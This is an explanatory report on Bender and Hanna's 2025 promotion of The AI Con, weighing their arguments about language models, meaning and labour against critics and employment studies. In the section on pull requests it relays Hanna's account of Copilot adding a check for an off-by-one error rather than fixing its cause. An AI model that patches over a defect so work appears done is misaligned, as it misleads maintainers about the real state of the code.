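# Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna's 2025 talks and podcast interviews on The AI Con

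## Who are Bender and Hanna, and what did they do to promote The AI Con in 2025?

*The AI Con* is a 2025 book by Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Bender and Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for unrelated kinds of automation. They say companies use "AI hype", meaning exaggerated claims about what these systems can do or will become, to justify taking people's data and making their jobs worse. Between March and October 2025, they made this argument at bookshops and universities and on dozens of podcasts, while continuing to host their own podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

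### The authors and their terms

Bender is a computational linguist who specialises in grammar engineering, which involves building by hand a computer-readable model of a language's grammar that connects strings of words to representations of their meaning. In 404 Media's March 2026 interview *The Marketing Tricks of "Artificial Intelligence"*, she dated her interest in the social effects of language technology to 2016, when a former doctoral student told her that the department's master's programme ought to have an ethics class. She could find nobody to teach it, so she taught it herself from January 2017. By about 2019, colleagues were making what she considered outlandish claims that language models understood text, and she started to argue back.

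A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. During training, it predicts the next word in a passage, and software compares the prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the real word more probable. This happens an enormous number of times. To write, the program picks a word using its estimates, adds it to the text and repeats. A large language model has billions of parameters or more and learns from a vast body of text. Companies usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks before selling it as a chatbot.

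In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. BERT, a 2019 model on their list, had 340 million parameters, and Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion. They warned about the energy that training consumes, data sets too large to document, and the prejudices that models absorb from those data. They also warned that readers find intentions in any fluent text, even when a program has assembled it by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means governed by chance.) Gebru, who shared first authorship with Bender, lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. Five years later, Bender told 404 Media that the paper had two faults. It left out what researchers already knew about data workers, the often poorly paid people who label and filter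 training material, and she and her co-authors had thought it unlikely that many people would get excited about machine-written text.

Hanna earned degrees in computer science and sociology, then a doctorate in sociology at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according to her DAIR profile page, *Alex Hanna*. She studied how Egyptian protest movements used social media. For her dissertation she built a small language model that picked out features of protests from newspaper reports, and as she worked on it she grew more worried that police could use the same kind of tool to identify organisers. She later joined Google's Ethical AI team and left for DAIR in February 2022, according to Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2022). Timnit Gebru had founded the nonprofit two months earlier to expose possible harms from AI and support research that benefits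 communities.

Bender and Hanna call their two groups of opponents boosters and doomers. Boosters say AI will bring enormous benefits and should arrive fast. Doomers fear that advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity. Many people they call doomers reject the word. The neutral term is "AI safety advocate", meaning someone who works or argues to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Bender and Hanna reject both groups from the first pages of the book, which begin at a US Senate forum in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to machines killing everyone. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna then turn to Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in January 2020 because face-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a thief.

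### A podcast that began as a joke in a group chat

The two met online in 2020 and worked together on papers about how badly AI researchers handled data and tests. They also often debunked inflated claims on social media, usually in long threads of short posts, but this didn't work when the claim came in an hour-long video. The show's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2024), credits the solution to their colleague Margaret "Meg" Mitchell, who also co-wrote the parrots paper. In April 2022 she suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy whose characters have to watch terrible science-fiction films and joke to get through them.

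In August 2022, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, published "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", an essay listed as a sixty-minute read. Bender did not want to answer it paragraph by paragraph, so she asked the group chat who would help her give it the Mystery Science Theater 3000 treatment. She had never seen the show, but Hanna was a fan. They streamed the first session on 31 August, lost about twenty minutes to technical problems, and needed two more sessions to finish the essay. Guests joined from the fourth stream, DAIR paid for a producer, and the recordings became a podcast in spring 2023.

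The format has changed little. Bender and Hanna choose a "hype artifact", such as a company announcement, a research paper or a news feature. They read it aloud, stopping to object, joke and look up the footnotes. In April 2025, for instance, they went through *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of very powerful AI. Viewers heckle in the chat, and the hosts read out the best comments. Most episodes end with "Fresh AI Hell", a quick review of recent news items that appalled them.

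The book began when a literary agent approached Bender after *New York Magazine* profiled her in early 2023, and she brought in Hanna. They wrote it remotely and met in person only in March 2025, when Bender came to California to debate the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck. In the podcast interview *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Bender called the book an "outgrowth" of their show. She said the main difficulty was making a case that could stand by itself, because on the show they always have somebody else's text to argue against.

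### Ridicule as praxis

"Ridicule as praxis" is Hanna's phrase for mocking inflated claims as a deliberate political method. Praxis is an academic word for action guided by theory. Bender and Hanna give several reasons for this method, some more persuasive than others.

The first is stamina. Hanna told 404 Media that the material is depressing and that laughing at it with other people keeps the two of them sane. At a Seattle event, their interviewer, Anna Lauren Hoffmann, asked why Bender and Hanna were doing this by choice when the characters in the television show are forced to watch bad films. In their podcast's third-anniversary episode, Hanna and Bender (2025), Bender recalled answering that everybody had to live in the hype even though nobody had consented to it.

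Hanna also thinks that jokes strip away authority that powerful people have not earned. Her example was the claim on SpaceX's website that space is a good place for data centres because it is cold. She pointed out that space is a vacuum, which is an excellent insulator, and said people take such claims from Elon Musk seriously because they think he is clever. She is right that cold surroundings do not carry heat away when there is no air, but spacecraft still shed heat by radiating it. Joking about the claim does not settle whether the idea is practical, which depends on how big and heavy the radiators would have to be.

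Bender puts more emphasis on showing doubters that they aren't alone. Listeners often tell her they thought they were the only ones with doubts. When a student asked how to refuse AI without being a stick in the mud, she told the student to be one, because it gives other people firm ground to stand on. Hanna's audience figures fit this account. The podcast passed 250,000 downloads by September 2025, and about 124,000 of them came that year, many after the book appeared. These figures are decent evidence that mockery attracts people who already have doubts about AI, but much weaker evidence that it gives anyone new doubts.

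### The tour

The talks began before the book was published. Hanna spoke about it online to Illinois State University on 18 March and then at Lafayette College and Purdue, and Bender gave a keynote at Illinois State on 16 April. The launch on 8 May was an online conversation with the writer Vauhini Vara that drew more than 350 people. HarperCollins published the book in the US on 13 May, and the Bodley Head published it in Britain on 22 May. The schedule below comes from The AI Con's *Events*, except for one partner's name, which comes from an earlier flyer.

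| Date (2025) | Place | Speaking | In conversation with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Online, DAIR | Both | Vauhini Vara |
| 12 May | Online, Family Action Network | Both | Timnit Gebru |
| 15 May | City Lights, San Francisco | Both | Khari Johnson |
| 16 May | San Jose State University | Both | Rhonda Holberton |
| 17 May | Russian River Books & Letters, Guerneville | Both | Wendy Liu |
| 18 May | Clio's, Oakland | Both | Tamara Kneese |
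| 19 May | Elliott Bay Book Company, Seattle | Both | Anna Lauren Hoffmann |
| 20 May | Third Place Books, Lake Forest Park | Both | Meg Mitchell |
| 2 June | A Room of One's Own, Madison | Both | Emily Mills |
| 4 June | Women & Children First, Chicago | Both | Alejandro R. |
| 5 June | Prologue Books and WOSU, Columbus | Both | Kathryn Campbell-Kibler |
| 6 June | Online, Data & Society | Both, with Karen Hao | Tamara Kneese |
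| 20 June | University of Edinburgh | Hanna | Shannon Vallor |
| 25 June | University of Technology Sydney | Bender | Carl Rhodes |
| 30 June | Weizenbaum Institut, Berlin | Hanna | Milagros Miceli |
| 1 July | RMIT University, Melbourne | Bender | Kobi Leins |
| 12 July | Writers with Drinks, San Francisco | Hanna | Group reading |
| 15 July | University of Oxford | Bender | Catherine Pope |
| 16 July | Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery | Bender | Guy Emerson |
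| 15–16 August | WorldCon, Seattle | Both | Panels |
| 21 October | Town Hall Seattle | Both | Austin Jenkins |

A roundtable at Berkeley on 2 October took place between the last two events. Bender and Hanna appeared at the 6 June event with Karen Hao, a journalist whose book *Empire of AI* had just come out. WorldCon is a science-fiction convention.

Many of their conversation partners were friends or allies. Gebru and Mitchell had written the parrots paper with Bender, Hoffmann is a friend of Hanna's, and Kneese had been a guest on the podcast. Leins had already interviewed Bender in Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender*, and called her "an incredible voice in this space". None of the named partners spoke for a chatbot maker or an AI safety organisation. This is not unusual for a book tour, but it meant the harder questions had to come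 from the audience.

In Sydney, a man told Bender that she seemed a little fearful of AI, and that his company was using "next generation" models with emotional intelligence to provide mental health care to people in Africa. Bender later called this the most surreal question of the tour and estimated that she had given about 60 percent of a good answer. Other people asked what would happen when the investment bubble burst, which Hanna said was a matter for economists. Many wanted practical advice because their bosses were telling them to build or use something they thought was a bad idea. Bender and Hanna suggested asking what exactly the system was for, how anyone would know that it worked, and whether something simpler would do.

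### Friendly hosts and less friendly ones

The AI Con's press page, *News*, lists 53 items, not counting one duplicate. About 26 are podcasts and 8 are radio or television programmes; the other 19 are articles, reviews, excerpts and reading lists. Twenty-one of the 53 fall between 12 and 20 May. The page omits at least one interview, with the programme *This Is Hell!* in early June.

Several of the hosts largely agreed with their guests. Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, a site Bender and Hanna both write for, mostly invited them to expand on concerns from the book. When Hanna cited from memory a Danish survey of 25,000 workers as showing more or less no gain in productivity from AI tools, Hendrix moved on to labour organising without asking about the study. The host of Voices of VR praised their "needed critical look". A friendly interviewer at 404 Media did ask a harder question, whether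 they had changed their minds about anything, and Hanna conceded that a language model might be justified for a narrow, carefully tested job. Her example was a human rights group that uses one to extract facts from police reports, though she was still uneasy about how companies had built the technology.

Bender and Hanna had less patience with being challenged. Bender said the question they heard most often was some version of "what are the good uses of AI?", which she found tedious, and Hanna advised hosts never to ask it. Hanna said she liked curious interviewers, in contrast to those who take a position and demand that the guest change their mind. Both complained about one podcaster, whom they declined to name, who seemed either not to have read the book or not to have understood it. Bender remembered disputing the premise of every question. She had a similar complaint from March, before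 the tour. In *Media*, her list of press appearances, she wrote that the host of Vox's *Good Robot* series had talked over her and misrepresented one of her thought experiments.

Some of this is fair criticism of bad interviewing. But asking about good uses of AI is also the simplest way to test a book called *The AI Con*, and an author who treats the question as a nuisance will get less practice at answering it.

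### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers often commented on the book's tone. The Guardian called it "refreshingly sarcastic". Kirkus Reviews, in a review also titled *The AI Con*, called the book "a refreshingly contrarian take" and noted that Bender and Hanna acknowledge some modest successes, such as spell-checking and medical image processing. Walters (2025), in *The ouroboros of hype*, a review for the design magazine *Eye*, found the book smartly written and often funny, and traced its "rollicking tone" to the podcast.

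The same quality put others off. In its review's headline, New Scientist called the book a "one-sided attempt" to puncture the AI bubble. Jerry Lawson, writing for the legal research site LLRX, complained that Bender and Hanna often preferred snark to substance and gave too little space to technical detail or possible benefits. He thought *AI Snake Oil*, an earlier book on some of the same topics, was more careful.

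Bender and Hanna continued to give interviews in 2026, including one in January with the writer Robert Wright on his NonZero podcast. They were still releasing episodes of their own show that November.

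## Why do they call AI a con, and does the argument hold?

In May 2025, on Because Language's *The A.I. Con (with Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna)*, linguist and podcast host Daniel Midgley asked Bender whether AI was really a con or just a field where grifters did well. She said it had always been a con and that it worked on several levels. At the bottom, she said, companies take a program that imitates how people communicate and sell it as one that understands. Other pitches depend on that claim, such as a tutor for every child (so schools need fewer teachers) or a therapist for people who can't get one. At the top, companies say they must have everyone's data and vast capital, because otherwise somebody else, usually China, will build the bad version.

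Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" does not name one kind of technology. They say the name and the chat window lead people to imagine a mind, which helps sell products. They conclude that people should drop the name and say what a given system automates.

### One name for many machines

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traced the name to a funding proposal. In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues asked for money for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College. They wanted to work on programming languages, artificial neurons, machines that improve themselves and several other problems. Bender thinks they needed a single name for all this that would appeal to funders and set them apart from cybernetics, the neighbouring field associated with Norbert Wiener. They also presented the idea that a machine could simulate every feature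 of intelligence as a "conjecture", which spared them from defining intelligence or defending the idea.

Companies and researchers now use the name "AI" for software that predicts the shapes of proteins, plays Go, translates, recommends products, matches photographs of faces and writes text. Bender worries that when one of these products works well, people trust the others more. On Voices of VR she described somebody who likes an answer from ChatGPT, whose camera also focuses well, and who thinks both are the same technology. That person will more readily accept "AI" in decisions about social services. Midgley's co-host, Hedvig Skirgård, knew of a milder case, in which her friends' bosses wanted a large language model for jobs that ordinary text-recognition software has done well for 15 years.

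The word "vehicle" covers both bicycles and oil tankers without misleading buyers, because they can tell the two apart. Skirgård's anecdote suggests that some buyers can't do this with products called AI, though Bender offers examples of this and no measurements. Her claim that the systems are all separate and "purpose-built" is now partly out of date, since a single language model can translate, write code and describe photographs. Protein prediction is still a different product, so the name "AI" is more misleading about the whole field than about chatbots.

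Bender uses ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, to show how people imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text. ELIZA followed simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender's explanation comes from linguistics. Words do not carry meaning on their own, so a listener works out what the speaker must have been trying to convey, given what the two know about each other, and this means imagining a mind. People do the same with a chatbot's text out of habit, and programmers encourage it by having the chatbot call itself "I".

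Bender calls this a parlour trick and links it to the $252.3 billion invested in AI worldwide in 2024 and to AI's 64 percent share of all funding for American start-ups in the first half of 2025. These figures show that investors were enthusiastic, but not that a mistaken belief in machine minds was the reason, since an investor could have expected useful software without holding that belief. "Con" also suggests that the sellers know what they are selling is fake. Some may, but many people in the industry plainly believe what they say, and "delusion" would be a fairer accusation against them.

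### Questions to ask of any automation

Bender's practical advice does not depend on anyone's motives. She told Hendrix that people should think of automation instead of AI and ask a series of questions that don't require knowing how the system works. If the seller can't or won't answer, that is a strong reason to refuse. She used two examples, automatic transcription and software that claims to identify criminals from photographs, but covered only the input and output for each. The later rows of the table extend her examples.

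| Question | Automatic transcription | Detecting criminals from faces |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in, and what comes out? | A recording of speech; a written transcript | A photograph; the label "criminal" or "not criminal" |
| Can the input yield the output? | Yes, because the words are in the recording | No, because "criminal" is a social category and a face does not contain it |
| Whose work went into the training data, and do the data fit the use? | People typed out recordings; software that learned from newsreaders may fail in a noisy clinic | Police and courts supplied the labels, so the software learns whom they caught |
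| How did the maker evaluate it, and does that match the use? | Count the wrong words in recordings like the user's own | Beating chance on one set of photographs does not make the task a sensible one |
| Who benefits, and who may be harmed? | Deaf viewers gain; a patient may suffer if a dose comes out wrong | The seller gains; people with the wrong sort of face may lose their liberty |
| What recourse is there? | Play the recording again | Very little, since the photograph contains nothing to check |

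These are good questions, and they quickly separate the two products. The weak point is in the second row, because somebody has to judge what information the input holds. It is easy to judge whether a face contains information about a criminal record, but other cases can be much harder. Bender's best-known judgement of this kind is about text.

### Form, meaning and an octopus

The dispute began with a blog post and a response to it, which set off a long Twitter argument in 2018, according to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*. Bender grew tired of it, and her colleague Alexander Koller suggested settling the matter with an academic paper. (It won an award, but people kept arguing with her.)

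*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), a paper on natural language understanding (NLU), defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. It defines meaning as the link between a form and something outside language, which is what the speaker is trying to get across. Bender and Koller write meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding means getting from e to i. Dictionary meaning helps but isn't enough. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you have to work out that she wants your hand inside your coat.

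A language model in the strict sense learns only by predicting text. Its training data contain many expressions but none of the intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is brilliant at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be B. It handles small talk well. When A describes her new coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar-sounding messages, and A is satisfied. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks, and she begs for help making a weapon.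 They say the octopus would fail at this point because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give ordinary bear-safety advice. One obvious reason is that the octopus overheard only two castaways, while a chatbot's training text includes many pages about bears. Bender and Koller argued that more text would not be enough, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can also learn patterns that apply to messages it has never seen, and this seems to be where their prediction went wrong.

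This doesn't refute their conclusion about meaning, since a chatbot that gives good advice may still not know, in their sense, what a bear is. They had allowed for such a result. If software learned to translate well from unpaired text in two languages, they wrote, this would seem to contradict them, but one could also conclude that good translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who draws that conclusion has to accept that a system can be very good at a language task without understanding the language.

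### What the critics said, and what Bender answered

Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on 25 March 2025. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that machine understanding was an extraordinary claim and needed extraordinary evidence, with the training data open to inspection. In her view, text that looks like reasoning might only show how closely a system models its training data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks, the standard test sets companies use to compare models, don't show understanding, and said that one has to probe a system in conversation. He said understanding was "in the eye of the beholder" and that the better question was whether a chatbot had helped a person understand more.

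This concedes a lot to Bender, who argues that the beholder supplies the understanding. Bubeck's argument was stronger when he talked about results. He said that within a couple of years models had gone from school mathematics to problems that no human could solve alone, and that he was excited to see the next three years. Neither liked the term "AI", though Bubeck's reason was that language models are intelligent in a different way from people.

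Whether chatbots are useful came up more often than whether they understand. In May 2025 the host of the Big Technology Podcast gave a trip to Paris as his example of what a chatbot was good for, and the argument over it lasted about fourteen minutes. On Voices of VR, Bender said she usually responds to such examples by asking what the person does with the output. If they say they can check it, she asks how long that takes and what a mistake would lead to. If they say it saves time, she asks whether they get the benefit or their employer just gives them more work. She had recently tried this on another host, who wore a device that recorded his day and wrote him a diary entry. He admitted that at least half of what it wrote was wrong and agreed with her about other people's privacy, but said he would keep using it.

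Skirgård was a harder case. She gives a chatbot a computer script that doesn't work, tries the fix it suggests and checks whether the results are reasonable. This use has a clear input and output and an evaluation that exactly matches it, so it does well on several of Bender's own questions. Bender gave a friendly reply, saying it was good to have a specific use and to stick to ones you can verify, but warned that chatbots invent software packages and that criminals publish malware under the invented names. She was less happy about Skirgård's other use, finding papers by researchers outside her own circle, and recommended a reference librarian. Yet three weeks later, on Voices of VR, Bender said she saw "no beneficial use case" for machines that produce synthetic text. That is hard to reconcile with her reply to Skirgård unless the harm to other people outweighs every benefit to the user,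 which Bender would need to show case by case.

Brad DeLong, a Berkeley economist who likes Bender and Hanna's podcast, had a different complaint. After attending an October 2025 panel on the book at which Hanna spoke but Bender was not on the programme, he wrote in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* (DeLong, 2025) that the speakers agreed about what AI was not but hardly said what it was. He also thinks the hype is delusional, but he found it astonishing that anyone could get this much out of a statistical model of word sequences, a kind of model researchers have had for a very long time. He thought an AI sceptic's most important task was to explain what the technology is, because otherwise nobody can explain why rich and apparently sensible people are betting hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

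Bender answers part of this in her encyclopedia article, where she declines to define AI and describes what people use the idea for, such as naming a research field, hiding human labour or shifting blame for decisions. That explains why the word is useful to people who sell things, but it does little to explain why the machines work as well as they do, which is DeLong's puzzle. The best answer from Bender's side is probably an older one from Bender and Koller. They wrote that the octopus learns a "reflection" of what A and B meant, because people choose their words for reasons and the reasons leave patterns. With enough text, the reflection might be very detailed.

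Wright (2026) spent most of the last half hour of *The Case Against AI*, a seventy-minute conversation from January 2026, on meaning, understanding and whether language models are black boxes. One topic was the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. He seems from outside to understand Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so no performance, however good, could count against his argument. Bender and Koller took more of a risk by predicting that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, since people can look for that failure.

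Bender finds it suspicious when researchers say they don't know where a model's abilities come from. Without a theory of how a system gets its results, she writes, claims about its "capabilities" are unsupported, and testers may be mistaking patterns of words for reasoning. This is a fair warning about benchmarks, but it is too strict as a general rule. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how. Bender had not softened by April 2026, when she told the New Books Network, "We know that they don't understand."

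The following month Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, corrected some things people say about her. She has never called "AI" a stochastic parrot, because she rejects the term "AI". She also objected to reports that she called models "just" stochastic parrots. "Just" places a thing low on a scale, as in "just five feet tall", whereas she meant the phrase to make vivid what a language model does when it produces text. On this reading, calling a model a stochastic parrot implies nothing about how good its text can be.

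### When training includes more than text

On Voices of VR, Bender said that form is the only training data a language model has. That was roughly true of the models she and Koller wrote about in 2020, but developers have since added a stage of training by trial and error. They give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks each one, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. In 2024 OpenAI released a model trained partly this way. Bender called the model a "magic trick" and then complained, in her list of press appearances, that *The Atlantic* had made this sound like praise.

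Bender and Koller's own paper shows why the extra stage matters. Besides the octopus, they imagined a model that reads all the code on a public website written in Java, a programming language, and then has to run a program. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. A model that has seen only the code, and never what it does, cannot learn that function. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, short checks of what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to interpret them, and said it would then have "partial grounding".

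Trial-and-error training does something very similar. The developer runs the code and feeds the result back, so the model gets information about what programs do as well as what they look like. By Bender and Koller's own definitions, then, a model trained this way on code is not "trained only on form". A program that checks proofs can provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics. Many models also learn from pictures with captions, and Bender and Koller called research on pairing text with pictures exciting.

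It's much less clear how far this extends. Learning what a Java program returns doesn't teach a model what a frightened woman on an island wants. The 2020 argument still has some force for everyday conversation. But it was about what the training data lacked, so Bender can't apply it to newer systems without looking at what their developers added.

### Misleading, uncomprehending or incapable?

Bender and Hanna mix three claims in their talks: that the label "AI" misleads people, that the systems don't understand, and that they aren't very capable. Bender's essay on the parrot metaphor suggests that she would rather not be held to the claim about capability, but she and Hanna make it anyway. Bender said at the museum that synthetic text is "worse than nothing" in schools, hospitals and courts, and she told Midgley that chatbots only make papier-mâché out of their training data.

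Mathematics is a good place to test the papier-mâché description, because an answer there is right or wrong whatever the reader imagines. In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had assumed in many other results. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, or about a billion for 30 variables. The hypothesis was that even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gave a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and reported that an internal version of its language model Claude had found the core of it with no human input. OpenAI's AI had refuted the hypothesis separately. Lance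 Fortnow (2026), a computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's result came with a proof checked in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

On Voices of VR, Bender said of chatbot text, "If it makes sense, it's because we're making sense of it." That can't be the explanation here, because Lean checks the proof mechanically. People do have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they care about, but the proof's validity doesn't depend on their interpretation. The model also couldn't have copied the answer, since nobody had one. Perhaps it recombined things it had read. In that case, recombination is far more powerful than "papier-mâché" suggests, and the claim that these systems aren't very capable is wrong for mathematics. The claim may still be right about a chatbot that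 stands in for a therapist, whose work a proof checker can't assess.

The refutation doesn't settle whether Claude understands anything. If understanding means recovering what a speaker intends, a theorem about 3-SAT is poor evidence either way. But under that definition, Bender's argument is less useful to the people she advises, because buyers can no longer infer from "it doesn't understand" what a system will fail to do. Whether a system that doesn't understand can still be dangerous is a separate question.

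Self-driving cars test the argument on a different technology. Bender's encyclopedia article lists them among the supposedly automatic systems that people monitor or simply run from behind the scenes. Hanna said on Voices of VR that the head of Cruise, a robotaxi company, had admitted that humans drove its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. Bender cites a 2023 CNBC headline with a weaker claim, that the cars relied on "human assistance" every four to five miles. Cruise, which stopped running taxis, was a reasonable example of hype, but Waymo is a worse one. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. Waymo found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. The cars still fail in odd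 ways, and California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

An honest robotaxi advertisement would mention the remote helpers, but the safety record is real even with their help. That record isn't evidence about chatbots, though, because robotaxis and chatbots have different inputs, outputs and ways to go wrong. Bender makes this point about the label "AI", and it applies to successes as much as to failures.

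## What harms to workers and data did they describe, and what does the evidence show?

Bender and Hanna's argument about work depends on what managers believe chatbots can do, not on whether chatbots understand anything. Hanna told Hendrix in May 2025 that AI isn't going to take your job, but it will "make your job shittier".

In rough outline, a company buys software that is supposed to write its product descriptions and lays off its writers. The descriptions turn out to be full of mistakes, so the company brings writers back as contractors, on lower pay, to fix them. Often they are the same people doing much the same work, but without a salary or job security. Hanna also described milder versions, in which employees keep their jobs but have to supervise a chatbot, work around it, or take on chores that used to be somebody else's.

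### Pull requests and a Danish survey

Hanna's first piece of evidence came from the public code repository for .NET, Microsoft's framework for building software. Microsoft's coding assistant, Copilot, had submitted a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer has to approve. Hanna warned that she might not have the details quite right, but as she told it, the code had an off-by-one error (counting one too many or one too few), and Copilot added a check for the error instead of fixing the cause. The maintainer then had to coax it into writing tests, while onlookers left sarcastic comments about how helpful it was. The example illustrates babysitting well but doesn't show how common it is, since few people share pull requests that went smoothly.

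She then said that large-scale data supported the anecdote, and cited the Danish survey. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, to take the survey in late 2024. About 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces responded. The economists linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. If pay rose by 5 percent in both groups, for example, the estimated effect of chatbots on pay would be zero.

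Users in the study reported saving 2.8 percent of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Chatbots had also created new tasks for 8.4 percent of workers, including some who never used them. Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect on pay or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 1 percent. They attributed this to modest time savings and to employers passing on very little of the gain. Hanna's summary, that there was no real gain or that new tasks had outweighed it, isn't quite accurate, because users did report saving time and the study did not claim that new tasks had used it up.

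Hanna was right that the gains were small, since experiments in some of the same occupations had often found gains of more than 15 percent. But she didn't mention the result that best supports her argument. Only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains showed up in their pay, so a worker who got 3 percent more done would earn 0.1 or 0.2 percent more.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) extended the pay records to December 2024 in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a retitled revision of their paper. They again found no effect on earnings or hours, this time ruling out effects above 2 percent. They also compared workplaces, which directly tests Hanna's process. If companies were laying people off because of promises about chatbots, the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use should have lost more staff than the others. They had not, even where the employer had also paid for its own chatbot and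 for training.

This is fairly strong evidence that the full cycle of layoffs and rehiring was rare in Denmark by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about the rest of Hanna's claim. The records cover only employees, so they would miss a freelance translator who lost half her clients, and they don't measure whether a job has become more tedious. Some of the new tasks were checking AI output, which sounds a lot like babysitting. But about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. People don't usually volunteer for something that makes their job worse, though they may do it to keep up with colleagues.

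Findings from US studies conflict. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found higher earnings in the occupations most exposed to language models and little or no effect on unemployment. The same paper describes payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by around 6 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but the firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it.

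*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compared US occupations by how much their exposure to AI had grown. In occupations where exposure grew more, the working week lengthened by about 12 minutes, hourly pay rose by about 2 percent (the least certain estimate) and the share of people working part-time fell by 0.74 percentage points. The change in employment was too small to distinguish from chance. If employers were moving staff into casual work on a large scale, part-time work would probably rise.

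### What AI agents can do with a freelancer's brief

Employment records show what companies have done so far, mostly with chatbots. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects already completed by professionals, nearly all freelance, to find out what newer systems could do. The projects included product designs, architectural plans, animations, games and data analysis. They had taken people a median of 11.5 hours. The median cost was $200 and the average was $633.

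An AI agent, a system that can use software and carry out many steps by itself, gets the client's brief and the files. For each project, three human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, equivalent to 6 out of 240. Agents produced corrupted files, childlike drawings and, in one case, an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Readers of Bender and Hanna's book could reasonably have taken these results that autumn as support for its argument.

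Scores rose in 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Part of the increase probably came from a better set-up, which gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise the work. On 9 November, Anthropic released a stronger model, described in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2* gives it 41.3 percent, equivalent to 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 percent.

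Mazeika and colleagues' index covers only some kinds of freelance work, so a score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of jobs. They left out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring and project management. They also left out work that was hard to judge on their web platform, such as back-end programming. The agents received complete briefs, whereas freelancers can spend much of their time finding out what the client wants.

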